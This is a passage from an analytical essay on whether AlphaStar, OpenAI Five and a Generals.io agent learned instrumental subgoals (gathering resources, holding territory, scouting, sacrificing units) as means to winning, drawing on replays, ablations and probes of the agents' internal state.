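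In another of the later strategies, the agent sacrificed two Oracles, an expensive type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers and make the opponent poorer. This makes sense as a means to winning, because the outcome depends on the two sides' relative strength. An agent that simply wanted to accumulate as much as possible would have less reason to do it.

Professional opinion on the extra workers was mixed. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft site Team Liquid, listed them among choices that professionals would consider questionable, though AlphaStar won. MaNa built workers without pause in the live game he won that January. He said afterwards that this had worked well, but that he had not yet tested it against very good Protoss players. Professionals in Korea's leading tournament do not appear to have adopted the practice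 in the next two years.

Volshok's measurements show that returns fall at about two workers per mineral deposit, so players have a reason to stop there besides the target of 16 that the game displays above each base. A reader commenting on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* suggested that the display was the only reason. *A Treatise on the Economy of SCII* adds that players keep to 16 when they have another base with room, since a worker there will collect more. Even at a full base, any of workers 17 to 22 can earn back its cost in a ten-minute game if the player starts building it in roughly the first seven minutes.

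Extra workers also limit the damage from raids. On Volshok's figures, losing six workers cuts a base's income by about 38% if it had 16, but by only about 12% if it had 22. Surviving workers can also move to a new base as soon as it opens. Either benefit could make extra workers useful for winning, but neither shows that AlphaStar built them for that reason.

Imitation could also explain AlphaStar's extra workers. Team Liquid compared AlphaStar with professionals, but DeepMind trained it on replays from a much wider range of players, some of whom may have built more workers than their bases needed because they were slow to found new bases. If AlphaStar learned the habit from them, it did not depart from human play. The agent trained only by imitation is therefore a better comparison than a professional player. If reinforcement learning increased the number of extra workers, that would be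 evidence that they helped the agent win.

AlphaStar did not always win when its economy was strong. In the live game that MaNa won, another reader of Team Liquid's report thought AlphaStar had a far higher income and a large enough lead in army strength to build a better mix of units. MaNa beat its army of Stalkers, a basic type of soldier, with Immortals, which are strong against them. He later said that the agents' worst habit was their reluctance to move on to more advanced units. This reluctance could be a failure to use resources well, but it also fits Bostrom's condition that technology is worth seeking only when its benefits outweigh its downsides. AlphaStar controlled Stalkers so precisely that in most of its games it could win without building anything better.

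Some of AlphaStar's spending may not have been a means to winning. Team Liquid reported that one agent built a very large number of Disruptors, whose explosive attacks also damaged its own units. DeepMind gave some agents an added incentive to build a particular unit, and if this was one of them, it was rewarded directly for part of its spending.

### Testing the economic claim on the replays

The figures published for the final version do not show whether AlphaStar built too many workers. Vinyals and colleagues charted how the Protoss agents' mix of units changed over 44 days, but left out workers for clarity. However, DeepMind released all the games that AlphaStar played on the public ladder. These include 30 games per race by the imitation agent, games by the agents midway through reinforcement learning, and 30 games per race by the final agents.

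Replay files contain the necessary data. Espinosa's *macro econ parser* describes software that extracts the number of active workers, how fast a player collects minerals and gas, and how much of each is left unspent. A researcher could compare the imitation agent's workers per base with the final agent's at the same minute of the game. Unspent minerals would show whether the final agent saved resources that it could have turned into soldiers. Worker production before major attacks would show whether it changed its spending when the game was close to being decided.

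Two problems would complicate the comparison. The final agent faced stronger opponents than the imitation agent did, and may have needed a larger economy for that reason alone. People also usually concede a lost game before the opponent has destroyed all their buildings, so the recording may end before an agent must choose between gathering more resources and finishing the game. A better experiment would play both agents against the same opponents and require those opponents to play to the end.

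No published study appears to have made the economic comparison, although the replays exist. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* examined how fast AlphaStar acted and how fairly its control of the game can be compared with a person's. Those measurements help explain how it won battles with basic units, but they do not show whether it kept building workers after they stopped being useful.

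## Map control, scouting and survival in recorded games

OpenAI Five's placement of wards is the clearest candidate for an instrumental subgoal in either system. The agents earned no reward for placing wards and did not copy the behavior from people, but nobody seems to have measured how well they placed them. There is more evidence on how the agents took territory and risked their units, although OpenAI's shaped rewards can explain much of what its heroes did.

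### Five heroes in one lane

Dota 2 teams mostly fight in three lanes, the paths that connect the two bases. Creeps walk down all three, so a team that leaves a lane empty gives up the gold and experience available there. At one stage of training, Berner and colleagues noticed that their agents preferred to move as a group of five down a single lane and fight any opponent they met. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the group lost the resources of the other lanes.

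Berner and colleagues describe this as a local minimum, a policy that small changes make worse even though a very different policy would be better. If one hero leaves the group for an empty lane, it can collect gold there, but the enemy may catch it alone, and the other four are weaker in a fight. The team benefits only when several heroes have learned to survive apart. The short horizon in early training probably made this harder to learn. With a 60-second horizon, a reward five minutes away is weighted at less than 1% of its full value, compared with about 70% at the final setting of 840 seconds. Controlling more of the map would have helped these agents, but they did not learn to do it at that stage.

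OpenAI responded by assigning each hero to a random set of lanes in each training game. A hero that left its lanes lost 9 points a minute, as much as it would gain by collecting 1,500 gold. An agent trained under this rule could therefore have spread its heroes across the map to avoid the penalty.

A later ablation compared training with and without the lane assignments. The assignments made little difference to the agents' skill, and Berner and colleagues concluded that they may not have been necessary. The experiment didn't measure where the heroes went, so we can't tell whether agents without assignments learned to spread out by themselves or stayed together and won in other ways. OpenAI's other small experiments used a 180-second horizon from the start. If this one did too, the longer horizon may have solved the problem that the assignments were meant to fix.

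The final agent moved its heroes back and forth across the map much more often than human teams do. People tend to give each hero an area and change it only occasionally. The lane penalty can't easily explain this movement, since the penalty discouraged heroes from leaving their lanes. But the policy could observe each hero's assignment, so it may have learned to roam only when the assignment allowed it.

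In the first game against OG, all five of OpenAI Five's heroes were attacking a tower in the middle lane when a few OG heroes came to save it. Just before the tower fell, most of the attackers left and chased the defenders a fair distance away. They did not put taking the tower above everything else, but OpenAI Five was rewarded for both towers and successful fights, so this choice does not show that it was considering the final result.

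### Roshan

Roshan is a powerful neutral monster that stays in one place on the map. A team that kills it can take the Aegis, the item that revives its holder. Early in training, OpenAI's agents were too weak to fight Roshan and learned never to approach it. They still avoided it when they were strong enough to win. Training can reinforce only what an agent tries, so agents that never approached Roshan could not discover that the fight had become worthwhile.

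OpenAI set Roshan's health at random in training games, anywhere from zero to its full value, so even weak heroes sometimes defeated it and gave the algorithm successes to reinforce. For example, if every level of health is equally likely and the heroes can win only when Roshan has a tenth of its health or less, they will succeed in about a tenth of their attempts. As the heroes grow stronger, they can win from higher levels.

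Killing Roshan fails the reward test, because OpenAI gave every hero 5 points when the team gained the Aegis. That equaled the reward for winning, although the Aegis reward shrank during the game, to 1.8 points per hero by minute 20. Despite this large reward, the agents did not seek out Roshan until OpenAI made the fight easier. As with AlphaStar's aircraft, an agent that learns by trial and error may miss a useful means if its early attempts all fail.

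### How AlphaStar held ground

A StarCraft II player takes territory mainly by building new bases, called expansions, beside fresh mineral deposits. Accounts of AlphaStar's games contain little about when it expanded or how long it kept each base. The closest evidence is its habit of putting extra workers at an existing base, which would have let it delay an expansion.

In Rock Paper Shotgun's 2019 interview *I spoke to Google about their AI*, the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch showed a game in which AlphaStar defended its ground with a wall, leaving a planned gap that it blocked with a single unit. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, attributed this to reinforcement learning and especially to exploiters, agents that DeepMind trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. An exploiter would probably sneak through any hole in a wall, he explained.

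Under this explanation, blocking the gap is a means of avoiding defeat. DeepMind did not reward AlphaStar for closing walls, although it may have learned from human players to leave a gap and put a unit there. The imitation agent's games on the public ladder could help show where the habit came from. If that agent often left its walls open and the final agent rarely did, the habit probably came from reinforcement learning.

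Holding several places at once also depends on how many of them a player can watch. AI Impacts found that the preliminary agents, which could view the whole map without moving a camera, used this to great effect against MaNa by controlling units in different places. The agent in the live game, which had to move a camera, seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its forces. This was only one game, and that agent had trained for half as long, so the camera may not have been the reason.

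As with the economy, a researcher could compare the imitation agent with the final agent by recording when each founded its expansions, how many soldiers it left to defend them and how long the expansions survived. If the final agent expanded earlier or defended its bases better against the same opponents, that would be evidence that it had learned to hold territory because doing so helped it win.

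### What OpenAI Five could see, and where it placed wards

When an enemy hero disappeared into the fog of war, OpenAI Five's policy kept receiving the hero's last visible state and the time since it was last seen. The policy also received a map of 100 tiles, with the fraction of each tile its team could see and the number of wards there, so it could detect gaps in its vision. In August 2018, OpenAI removed some observations that it labelled "cheating", so earlier games are weaker evidence about scouting.

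A ward keeps revealing the area around it after the hero who placed it has left. Once the script had bought a ward for a hero, the policy gave up little by placing it, so placing wards is not strong evidence that OpenAI Five valued information. The positions it chose are more useful evidence, because a ward on a route the enemy is about to take is more likely to change what the team does next than one beside the team's own base.

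OpenAI Five placed wards poorly at first. In a report on its August 2018 match against a team of Dota commentators, OpenAI wrote that the system often seemed to drop wards in the direction it was trying to move. The network had one output for both where to walk and where to place a ward, and the developers suspected that most of that output's capacity was used for walking. They split the output into two copies that could learn separately. A network diagram that OpenAI (2018) dated to the day after the match shows separate outputs for a ward's position.

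Early ward placement may therefore have been mostly a side effect of movement. The change allowed the policy to learn better positions, but it isn't evidence that the policy did. Berner and colleagues list several ways the final agent's play differed from people's, and none of them involves wards or scouting.

Counting wards in the recorded games would not fill this gap, because a team could place every ward its script bought without learning anything important. *Dispersing the fog of war* (2022), a paper on evaluating wards in games of this type, notes that most existing measures count the wards a player places and destroys, which does not show whether the wards were useful.

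A more direct test would let one copy of OpenAI Five choose where to place its wards and make another copy place them at random positions nearby. If the first copy won more often, its choices were helping it win. Researchers could then check whether it placed wards differently before attacking a tower and when defending its base. An agent that seeks information only as a means should place wards where what they reveal could change its next decision. Such results would rule out the simpler explanation that it dropped wards wherever it happened to be walking.

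### AlphaStar's camera and scouts

The fog of war limited what AlphaStar could see. In the version that played on the public ladder, the game also hid some details of visible enemy units outside the camera view. AlphaStar could reveal those details by moving the camera, but to clear the fog it had to send a unit that could otherwise have been mining or fighting.

Looking around also used up the final agent's actions, because DeepMind counted each camera movement toward the limit of 22 actions in any five seconds. The preliminary agents could look around without using actions, although DeepMind reported that they switched their attention between places about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did. If each switch had required a camera movement, they would have used about 11% of the 264 actions a minute that the later limit allowed.

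AlphaStar was weaker with a camera. When Vinyals and colleagues tested agents trained only by imitation, the version without a camera beat the built-in "Elite" opponent in 96% of games, compared with 87% for the version with one. An agent that used its camera well would therefore move it only when what it might see was worth giving up another action. It would not need to keep checking the same place, because it could remember what it had seen. In an online Q&A that he and Silver held, Vinyals said that AlphaStar's memory kept track of every camera position it had visited.

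Judgments of AlphaStar's scouting were mostly unfavourable. A reader commenting on a copy of the AI Impacts comparison wrote that the ladder agents scouted little, did not react properly to what they found, and did not switch to new unit types during a game. These are one person's impressions, and the failure to switch could have had causes other than poor scouting.

Another follower of the game said that AlphaStar looked for approaching armies and moved the right units to meet them, but saw no sign that it checked the opponent's buildings, which show what the opponent will be able to make later. This viewer withdrew the claim about buildings after watching Vinyals and Wünsch on the Pylon Show, a programme about StarCraft. By the viewer's account, they showed AlphaStar checking whether an opponent had built a Lair, which unlocks more advanced units, and trying but failing to hide one of its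 own buildings. Vinyals and Wünsch acknowledged, however, that AlphaStar was worse at scouting than at other parts of the game, and that this weakened some of its strategies.

*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* credits MaNa's victory in the live game to his careful scouting and to the Immortals that beat AlphaStar's Stalkers. AlphaStar's critics thought it rarely made adjustments like choosing an army to suit the opponent's.

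An agent that will not change its plan has little reason to scout. In the earlier example, scouting helped only because the player could switch between expanding and defending. A player who always expands wins just as often without scouting. AlphaStar might have scouted buildings less than professionals because it was worse at changing what it built in response. It adjusted more readily to enemy armies, and it also seems to have looked for them more.

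DeepMind's training may have contributed to this. The pseudo-rewards for following human build orders encouraged AlphaStar to keep to a plan regardless of what it learned about its opponent. But training against a varied population made opponents harder to predict, which should have made scouting more useful.

An early scouting trip to the opponent's base could also be imitation. To test this, researchers could start many games from the same position and vary only what the scout finds. If AlphaStar scouts at the usual time but then builds the same things in every game, it has probably copied the trip without learning to use it. If it changes what it builds in response and wins more often as a result, the trip serves a purpose.

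### Training with the opponent's view

AlphaStar's policy, which chose its actions, received only its own player's observations, so it could not see through the fog. In training, Vinyals and colleagues also used a value function that received the observations of both players. A value function estimates how well a player will do from the current position. The training algorithm compared this estimate with what actually happened, and made the agent's recent actions more likely if the result was better than expected or less likely if it was worse.

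Suppose AlphaStar's position looks even, but the opponent has a hidden army that reduces AlphaStar's chance of winning to 20%. A value function that receives only AlphaStar's observations might estimate 50%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a defeat is 0.5 worse than expected, and the algorithm penalizes AlphaStar's recent actions heavily. If the value function also receives the opponent's observations, it estimates 20%, and the defeat is only 0.2 worse than expected. This makes it easier for the algorithm to distinguish bad actions from a position that was already bad.

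In a simplified experiment, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against a fixed set of opponents. Agents whose value function used information from both sides won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents whose value function used information from only the agent's own side.

These figures measure how much the extra information helped AlphaStar learn, not how well it scouted. AlphaStar played on the ladder without the value function, which was needed only for training. Its learned behaviour could still depend on information it never saw. For example, it might have learned to build defences at a certain time because hidden attacks often came then in training. Someone watching the game could mistake this for a response to scouting.

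OpenAI Five's value function shared a network with the policy and received the same observations, so it had no access to the opponent's information. Berner and colleagues thought that giving it this information would be a promising change for Dota 2.

### Risk and sacrifice

Human players are often cautious with a hero that has little health left. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five seemed to have a finely tuned sense of when such a hero should attack anyway. The agent seems to have treated survival as a means, because it protected its heroes in some situations and risked them in others. OpenAI rewarded survival directly, but it also rewarded things a hero could gain by risking its life.

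The shaped reward favours some of these risks even if the agent isn't trying to win. Suppose two opposing heroes have the same health and would bring their killer the same gold and experience. OpenAI subtracted each team's rewards from the other's, so a team gains as many points by killing the enemy hero as it loses if its own hero dies. An attack is therefore worthwhile if the hero is more likely to kill than to be killed. This leaves out what happens afterwards, including the time a dead hero waits to return.

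Under OpenAI's formula, a hero with a tenth of its health has only 0.44 points of health reward left to lose, compared with 2 points for a hero at full health, and the penalty for death is the same for both. Trading a hero low on health for a healthy opponent can therefore increase the team's reward, and OpenAI Five may have learned to make such trades for that reason.

The reward for destroying towers could justify even greater risks. Destroying one of the least valuable towers gave the team 11.25 points in total, before the reduction for game time, while a hero's death subtracted 1 point plus the lost health and whatever the enemy gained from the kill. An agent might therefore sacrifice a hero to take a tower without calculating whether this made victory more likely. To tell whether an agent makes such a sacrifice for the shaped reward or to win, researchers would need positions in which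 the sacrifice earns less shaped reward but improves the team's chance of winning.

The agents did not always learn to be more careful when they had more to lose by dying. OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch after the match against OG. It became weaker when its heroes began using the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its holder dies and that either team can then pick up, which gives the holder an unusually good reason to stay alive. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too variable for the agent to predict reliably. When they removed it from the items on sale, the agent continued to improve.

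AlphaStar had no separate reward for keeping units alive, so its sacrifices are better evidence that it used units as a means. The clearest example is the two Oracles it gave up to disrupt an opponent's workers. The value of such a trade depends on what the opponent loses. Suppose a raid costs the attacker 300 minerals' worth of soldiers and kills six workers. Replacing the workers also costs 300 minerals, and if that takes a minute, the opponent loses about 350 more in income at the rate measured earlier. The opponent's total loss is then about 650 minerals, more than twice the attacker's.

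Wünsch, who advised DeepMind and co-wrote its paper, told DeepMind that AlphaStar knew exactly when to fight and when to withdraw. He also told Rock Paper Shotgun that it sometimes blew up its own units by mistake. A recording of AlphaStar losing units is therefore not enough to show that it deliberately sacrificed them. There should also be evidence that it gained something in return and that it makes similar trades more often when the likely gain is larger.

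None of these choices put the agent itself at risk. A separate copy of OpenAI Five's network controlled each hero, and that copy kept running while its hero was dead and could buy the hero back. The games can therefore show whether an agent protects useful pieces and gives them up when that helps, but not whether it would try to stay switched on, as Omohundro's chess robot would.

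## Experiments that removed rewards, human data or foresight, and readings of internal state

A Dota 2 agent that OpenAI rewarded only for winning learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently. A StarCraft II agent that DeepMind trained without human games rated below the game's easiest built-in opponent. By changing part of the training and comparing the resulting agents, researchers can separate explanations that recorded games cannot distinguish. But neither team reported how many resources these agents gathered, so the experiments are better evidence about how agents learn to win than about what they pursue along the way.

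### A Dota 2 agent rewarded only for winning

Berner and colleagues ran a small training experiment in which they switched off all the intermediate rewards and lengthened the agent's horizon from 180 seconds to one hour. A win 45 minutes away kept about 47% of its value under the longer horizon, whereas it would have kept less than a millionth under the shorter one.

OpenAI rated the agent with TrueSkill, where random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate. The win-only agent reached 155. OpenAI's hand-written bot, which can beat beginners but not amateurs, rates about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions rates 254. Four identical runs of OpenAI's standard small experiment differed by only about 2 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the agent's lead over the bot.

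The champion-beating agent also trained for far longer and on a much larger scale, so the gap between 155 and 254 doesn't measure how much the shaped reward contributed. Small runs with the shaped reward are a fairer comparison. They passed 175 and needed much less experience than the win-only run to reach a given rating. But the win-only run also had a different horizon, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the reward's effect.

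A reward at the end of the game can teach an agent to gather resources because the training algorithm relies on a value function, which estimates future reward. After each action, the algorithm calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimates before and after the action, and γ is the discount applied at each step. Suppose a hero collects some gold and the estimate rises from 0.500 to 0.505. With γ close to 1, δ is about 0.005, so the algorithm makes the action slightly more likely even though r was zero. The last two terms have the same form as the shaped rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless, with the value function in place of the designer's potential. The agent in effect learns its own shaped reward, which favours gold only as far as gold has predicted victory.

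The algorithm also credits an action for later changes in V, but with OpenAI's settings this credit shrinks by 5% at each step. After 75 steps, or ten seconds, only about 2% of it is left. An agent rewarded only for winning could therefore hardly have learned to collect gold in the fifth minute until its value function had learned that richer teams tend to win.

From watching the win-only agent's games, Berner and colleagues thought that it was less effective at the beginning but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. This may be because a value function can learn about late positions directly from the result, whereas its estimates for early positions depend on its estimates for later ones. If so, we would expect good play to appear first at the end of the game and spread backwards as training continued.

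Berner and colleagues did not measure the agent's resource gathering. Dota 2 teams spend much of the opening killing creeps for gold and experience, so the agent's weak opening may mean that it gathered too little, or that it gathered well but lost too many early fights. Scripts presumably still bought its items, as in OpenAI's other runs, so it did not have to learn how to spend gold to become stronger. The experiment shows that an agent can become fairly competent without any direct reward for resources. To find out whether this agent pursued resources as a means to winning, researchers would need to compare its income with that of the shaped-reward agent and check whether it stopped gathering when it could finish the game.

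OpenAI's experiment on reward sharing also suggests that shaped rewards helped by making it clearer which actions had worked. At the very start of training, agents learned fastest when each hero kept all its own rewards, even though this encouraged teammates to compete for gold. At higher ratings, agents that shared half their rewards learned fastest.

### AlphaStar without human games

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much AlphaStar depended on human data by adding the ways it used that data one at a time. To save computation, they limited the tests to one map, games between two Protoss players and at most 10¹⁰ training steps, and they left out the exploiters. They estimated each rating from 11,000 games, on a scale where a bot that never acts is rated zero.

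| Agent or bot | Elo rating |
|---|---:|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| AlphaStar trained without human data | 149 |
| Easiest built-in bot | 418 |
| Built-in "Elite" bot | 603 |
| AlphaStar trained only by imitation | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with summaries of human strategies as well | 1,540 |

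Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points above another has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a draw counts as half a win. This gives the agent without human data an expected score of about 18% against the easiest built-in bot and about 70% against the bot that never acts. A competent player would almost always beat the latter, so the agent had apparently not learned to finish games reliably.

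This result weakens the case that AlphaStar learned to run an economy by trying to win. The imitation agent could already run one, and the agent trained without human examples could hardly play. But Vinyals and colleagues did not report whether that agent mined, built workers or founded new bases. It may have learned to mine but failed to turn the minerals into an army. More training might also have helped, since they chose to stop at 10¹⁰ steps and did not show that learning had stopped by then.

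The ratings in the middle of the table also show how much AlphaStar relied on human play after its initial training. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitation agent's rating, enough for an expected score of about 62% against that agent. The penalty for departing from human play added another 380 points. Without the penalty, the agent may have lost useful human skills while it specialised in beating its current opponents. The penalty could have preserved good mining habits, good fighting habits or both, but the ratings don't show which.

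### Why the two results differ

Both experiments removed most human guidance, but they left the agents with very different problems. A Dota 2 hero can attack from the start, and creeps march towards the enemy base without orders. A StarCraft II player starts with workers and has to put up the right buildings in the right order before producing a proper soldier. If two beginners cannot do this, neither can easily destroy the other's base, so the game is likely to end in a draw, which gives the training algorithm a reward of zero whatever they tried.

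OpenAI also made Dota 2 easier with scripts that bought items and controlled the courier, and with filters that removed many actions that were unavailable at a given moment. In the games against OG, a hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions at an average step, depending on the hero. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶, and it had to learn how to spend minerals.

Random starting conditions may have helped the Dota 2 agent learn the value of resources. OpenAI varied each hero's initial gold, experience and level in training games. If a team with extra gold won more often, the value function could learn that gold predicts victory before the policy had learned to collect any. Berner and colleagues did not test whether the win-only agent benefited from this variation, but training without it would be a simple way to find out.

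The Dota 2 agent may also have had more practice. OpenAI's small experiments used about 3.9 million timesteps per training iteration, so they passed 10¹⁰ timesteps after about 2,500 iterations, and some ran for more than 5,000 iterations. But timesteps in the two games aren't equivalent, because AlphaStar chose how long to wait before its next action.

These differences affect how easily an agent can discover that resources are useful, not how useful they are. The low rating without human data is therefore weak evidence against Bostrom's thesis about skilled agents, but much stronger evidence against the assumption that any agent trained to win will find useful means by itself.

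### Later agents trained from scratch

Researchers have since trained StarCraft II agents from scratch on smaller tasks. One example is *Two-Bridge* (2026), a set of small maps that make agents choose between navigation and combat. Researchers trained these agents for 10 million steps without scripts, demonstrations or a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks. The agents can show whether fighting and reaching a place compete for an agent's attention, but maps of this kind do not test whether an agent would learn to run an economy.

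Generals.io, an online war game played on a grid, comes closer. Each player starts with one base, called a general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. The general produces one army unit every two turns, and each ordinary cell a player owns produces one every 50 turns. Fog of war hides everything except a player's own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows both players' total land and army.

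*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained from random parameters, without human games. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount and no reward for land or army. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it played on the public ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

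This is better evidence than AlphaStar or OpenAI Five that a reward for winning can lead to resource gathering. To capture a defended general, a player needs a larger force than the one defending it, and most of a player's army comes from territory. An agent that beats the best human players has therefore almost certainly learned to expand, and this one was not rewarded for expanding or shown how. However, Straka and colleagues did not measure how it gathered land, so the agent has not passed the switching test.

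Castles would be particularly useful for that test. A neutral castle holds 40 to 50 units, and a player must sacrifice as many to capture it. The castle then produces one unit every two turns, so it replaces those losses after 80 to 100 turns. Games the agent played against itself averaged about 730 turns. An agent that captures castles only as a means to winning should usually do so early, when the opponent cannot exploit its temporary weakness, and ignore them when it is likely to win within the next 80 turns. An agent that has learned a fixed habit of capturing castles might continue even then. Straka and colleagues released the replays of all 1,147 rated ladder games from those two months, so researchers could check this directly.

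Straka and colleagues made early training easier by starting the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart and increasing the distance over five stages. In the full game, the generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random rarely captures the other general. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of games against an opponent that moved at random. Like Roshan's variable health in OpenAI's training, the shorter distances made early success more likely without changing what counted as success.

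The curriculum also suggests testing the fully trained agent on boards with different starting distances between the generals and measuring how much land it takes before attacking. When the generals are only a few steps apart, a quick attack can end the game before extra land produces anything. Longer distances give the agent more time to benefit from expanding. If it takes less land when a quick attack would win, then its pursuit of land depends on whether land helps.

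Straka and colleagues also tested rewarding agents for resources. They trained four agents on the result alone and four with an additional shaped reward based on the ratios of the two players' armies and land. A 60% lead in army was worth 0.3 points, a 30% lead in land another 0.3, and larger leads earned nothing more. Unlike OpenAI's reward for gold, this reward followed Ng, Harada and Russell's rule, so it left the best policy unchanged.

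After 24 hours of training, the agents with the shaped reward led by about 150 Elo points on average. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to about 90. Two of the four pairs were then level, while the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points in the other two. Rewarding resources helped agents learn faster, but some agents without that reward caught up. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to shrink further with more training, though four pairs with such different results are not enough to establish that.

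An earlier Generals.io agent did worse when rewarded only for winning. Straka and Schmid reported in 2025 that without reward shaping, their agents became too aggressive and easy to exploit, and that the shaped agent won 71.9% of games against the unshaped one. Early versions of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also favoured quick attacks. An agent rewarded for winning can learn to gather resources, but it may first settle on a cruder strategy that works against its current opponents.

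### Longer horizons and winning

OpenAI tested how far ahead rewards could influence its agents by changing the horizon. Berner and colleagues define it as

H = T/(1 − γ),

where T is the game time between two decisions, about 0.133 seconds, and γ is again the discount. For γ = 0.9993, the formula gives 0.133/0.0007, or about 190 seconds. They call this 180 seconds, because the exact discount for that horizon, about 0.99926, rounds to 0.9993.

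Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent that had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it with different horizons, keeping the original horizon for one copy as a comparison. They started with a skilled agent because they expected long-term planning to appear only after an agent had learned the basics. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the starting agent, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), but the improvement became smaller as the horizon grew.

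The OpenAI Five team concluded that training could connect actions with rewards many minutes later. Agents need this to learn instrumental subgoals with delayed benefits, such as gathering gold for a fight ten minutes away. But these agents still received the shaped reward, and a longer horizon also gave winning more weight relative to immediate rewards. A win ten minutes away keeps about 3.6% of its value with a horizon of 180 seconds and about 43% with a horizon of 12 minutes, so it counts about 12 times as much relative to gold collected now. The agents may have won more often partly because training gave more weight to victory, rather than because they had learned longer plans.

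In another case where the shaped reward diverged from winning, OpenAI's team made an agent stronger by setting 128 of its parameters to zero. These parameters were left over from an experiment in which OpenAI varied team spirit between games and told the agent which of four values applied. After the team abandoned the experiment, the network still received the same 128 numbers in every game, and training continued to adjust them even though they no longer carried any information about the game.

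Berner and colleagues also changed these parameters in random directions, which always made the agent worse. Training only on results would have favoured moving them towards zero. The finding does not show that OpenAI Five gathered too much gold, because nobody identified what the altered agent did differently.

Training with a long horizon is also different from looking ahead during play. The horizon affects which actions training reinforces, and the resulting policy may respond well to familiar situations without looking ahead. An agent that searches ahead considers possible moves and their consequences before choosing one. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not run a separate search of this kind, so any look-ahead would have had to happen inside their networks.

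*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) compares play with and without search, or looking ahead, in Barrage Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. Its agent, Ataraxos, first beat a strong human player called Pim without search. With search, it then did substantially better, winning a 50-game series against him by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws, even though Pim had already learned about its style. Because the agent could beat a strong player without looking ahead, skilled play alone is not good evidence that an agent is working out the consequences of its actions.

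### Predictions from OpenAI Five's memory

Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent that attacked a tower had planned to destroy it or was just doing as much damage as possible in the next few seconds. To find out, they trained small additional networks to make predictions from OpenAI Five's memory, the numbers that the agent updates at each step and uses to choose its actions. One network predicted whether the team would win, another predicted each hero's final rank in wealth within its team, and others predicted which enemy buildings a hero would soon help to destroy.

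In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning changed in line with events. It fell at about five minutes, when OpenAI Five unexpectedly lost three heroes in quick succession. At about 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three opposing heroes, gathered its own heroes in the middle lane and advanced, and the prediction rose to 95%. The team also ran successive versions of Rerun on a recording of the game. Even an early, weak version's predictions partly reflected which side was ahead, and later versions' predictions came to match OpenAI Five's, although the two agents had trained separately.

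OpenAI Five's memory therefore contained information about winning, which an agent needs to adjust its subgoals according to whether they help it win. But OpenAI Five may not have used this information to choose actions. Training the win predictor also slightly affected the rest of the network, so some of the information may have been there because of that training.

The predictions about wealth and buildings had no such effect, because OpenAI prevented their training from changing the agent. The memory must have contained the relevant information for some other reason. The policy may have used it to plan, or the value function, which shared the same memory, may have used it to estimate future rewards. OpenAI rewarded the agent for destroying towers, so a good estimate of future reward depended on whether a tower was about to fall.

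The predictions for buildings discounted later events, with a horizon of two minutes. A hero certain to help destroy a tower one minute later would have a reading of about 0.61, not 1. The readings are therefore not ordinary probabilities, but a rise still means that the hero has become more likely to take part, or is likely to do so sooner.

In the game against OG, the heroes Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower in the bottom lane, and their predicted chances of helping to destroy it rose. OG's heroes then chased them away, and the predictions fell back to zero. Half a minute later, creeps destroyed the tower without them. Berner and colleagues describe this as a change of plan. The predictions also fell when most of the team left the tower in the middle lane to chase its defenders.

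A human spectator could make the same predictions without knowing the agent's plans, by seeing whether the heroes were attacking a tower or running away from it. OpenAI Five's memory contained information about the heroes' positions and recent actions, and the small network could have learned to use it in the same way. Predictions that rose before the heroes turned towards the tower would be better evidence, especially if a network that saw only the current state of the game could not make them. Even this would not show that the prediction influenced the agent's choice, because both could result from something else in the memory.

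The Generals.io agent raises the same problem for scouting. Its network uses attention, a mechanism that weights some parts of its input more than others, and Straka and colleagues found one component whose attention seemed to follow the opponent's hidden general. After the players had met but before the general was visible, this component gave the most weight to the correct 3 × 3 block of cells on 32% of turns, and to that block or one beside it on 79%. Uniformly random guesses would be right 1.6% and 12% of the time, but they are an easy standard to beat because the rules don't allow the opponent's general to be near the agent's own.

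Still, accuracy improved as the agent had more time after first contact to gather evidence, and the agent had no separate reward for finding the general. This suggests that training an agent to win can lead it to track useful hidden information. Straka and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether the component affected the agent's moves. They also did not measure whether the agent sent units to look for the general.

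### Changing an agent's plan

Researchers can test whether an internal prediction matters by altering it and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Some mistakes cannot be undone, so a player often has to think several moves ahead. The agent had no built-in model of the game and no search procedure.

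Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. An agent must form possible sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the resulting plan influence its actions. OpenAI's predictions bear mainly on the first condition. They could show that OpenAI Five's memory contained information about future actions, but not that the agent had compared alternatives or acted on the result.

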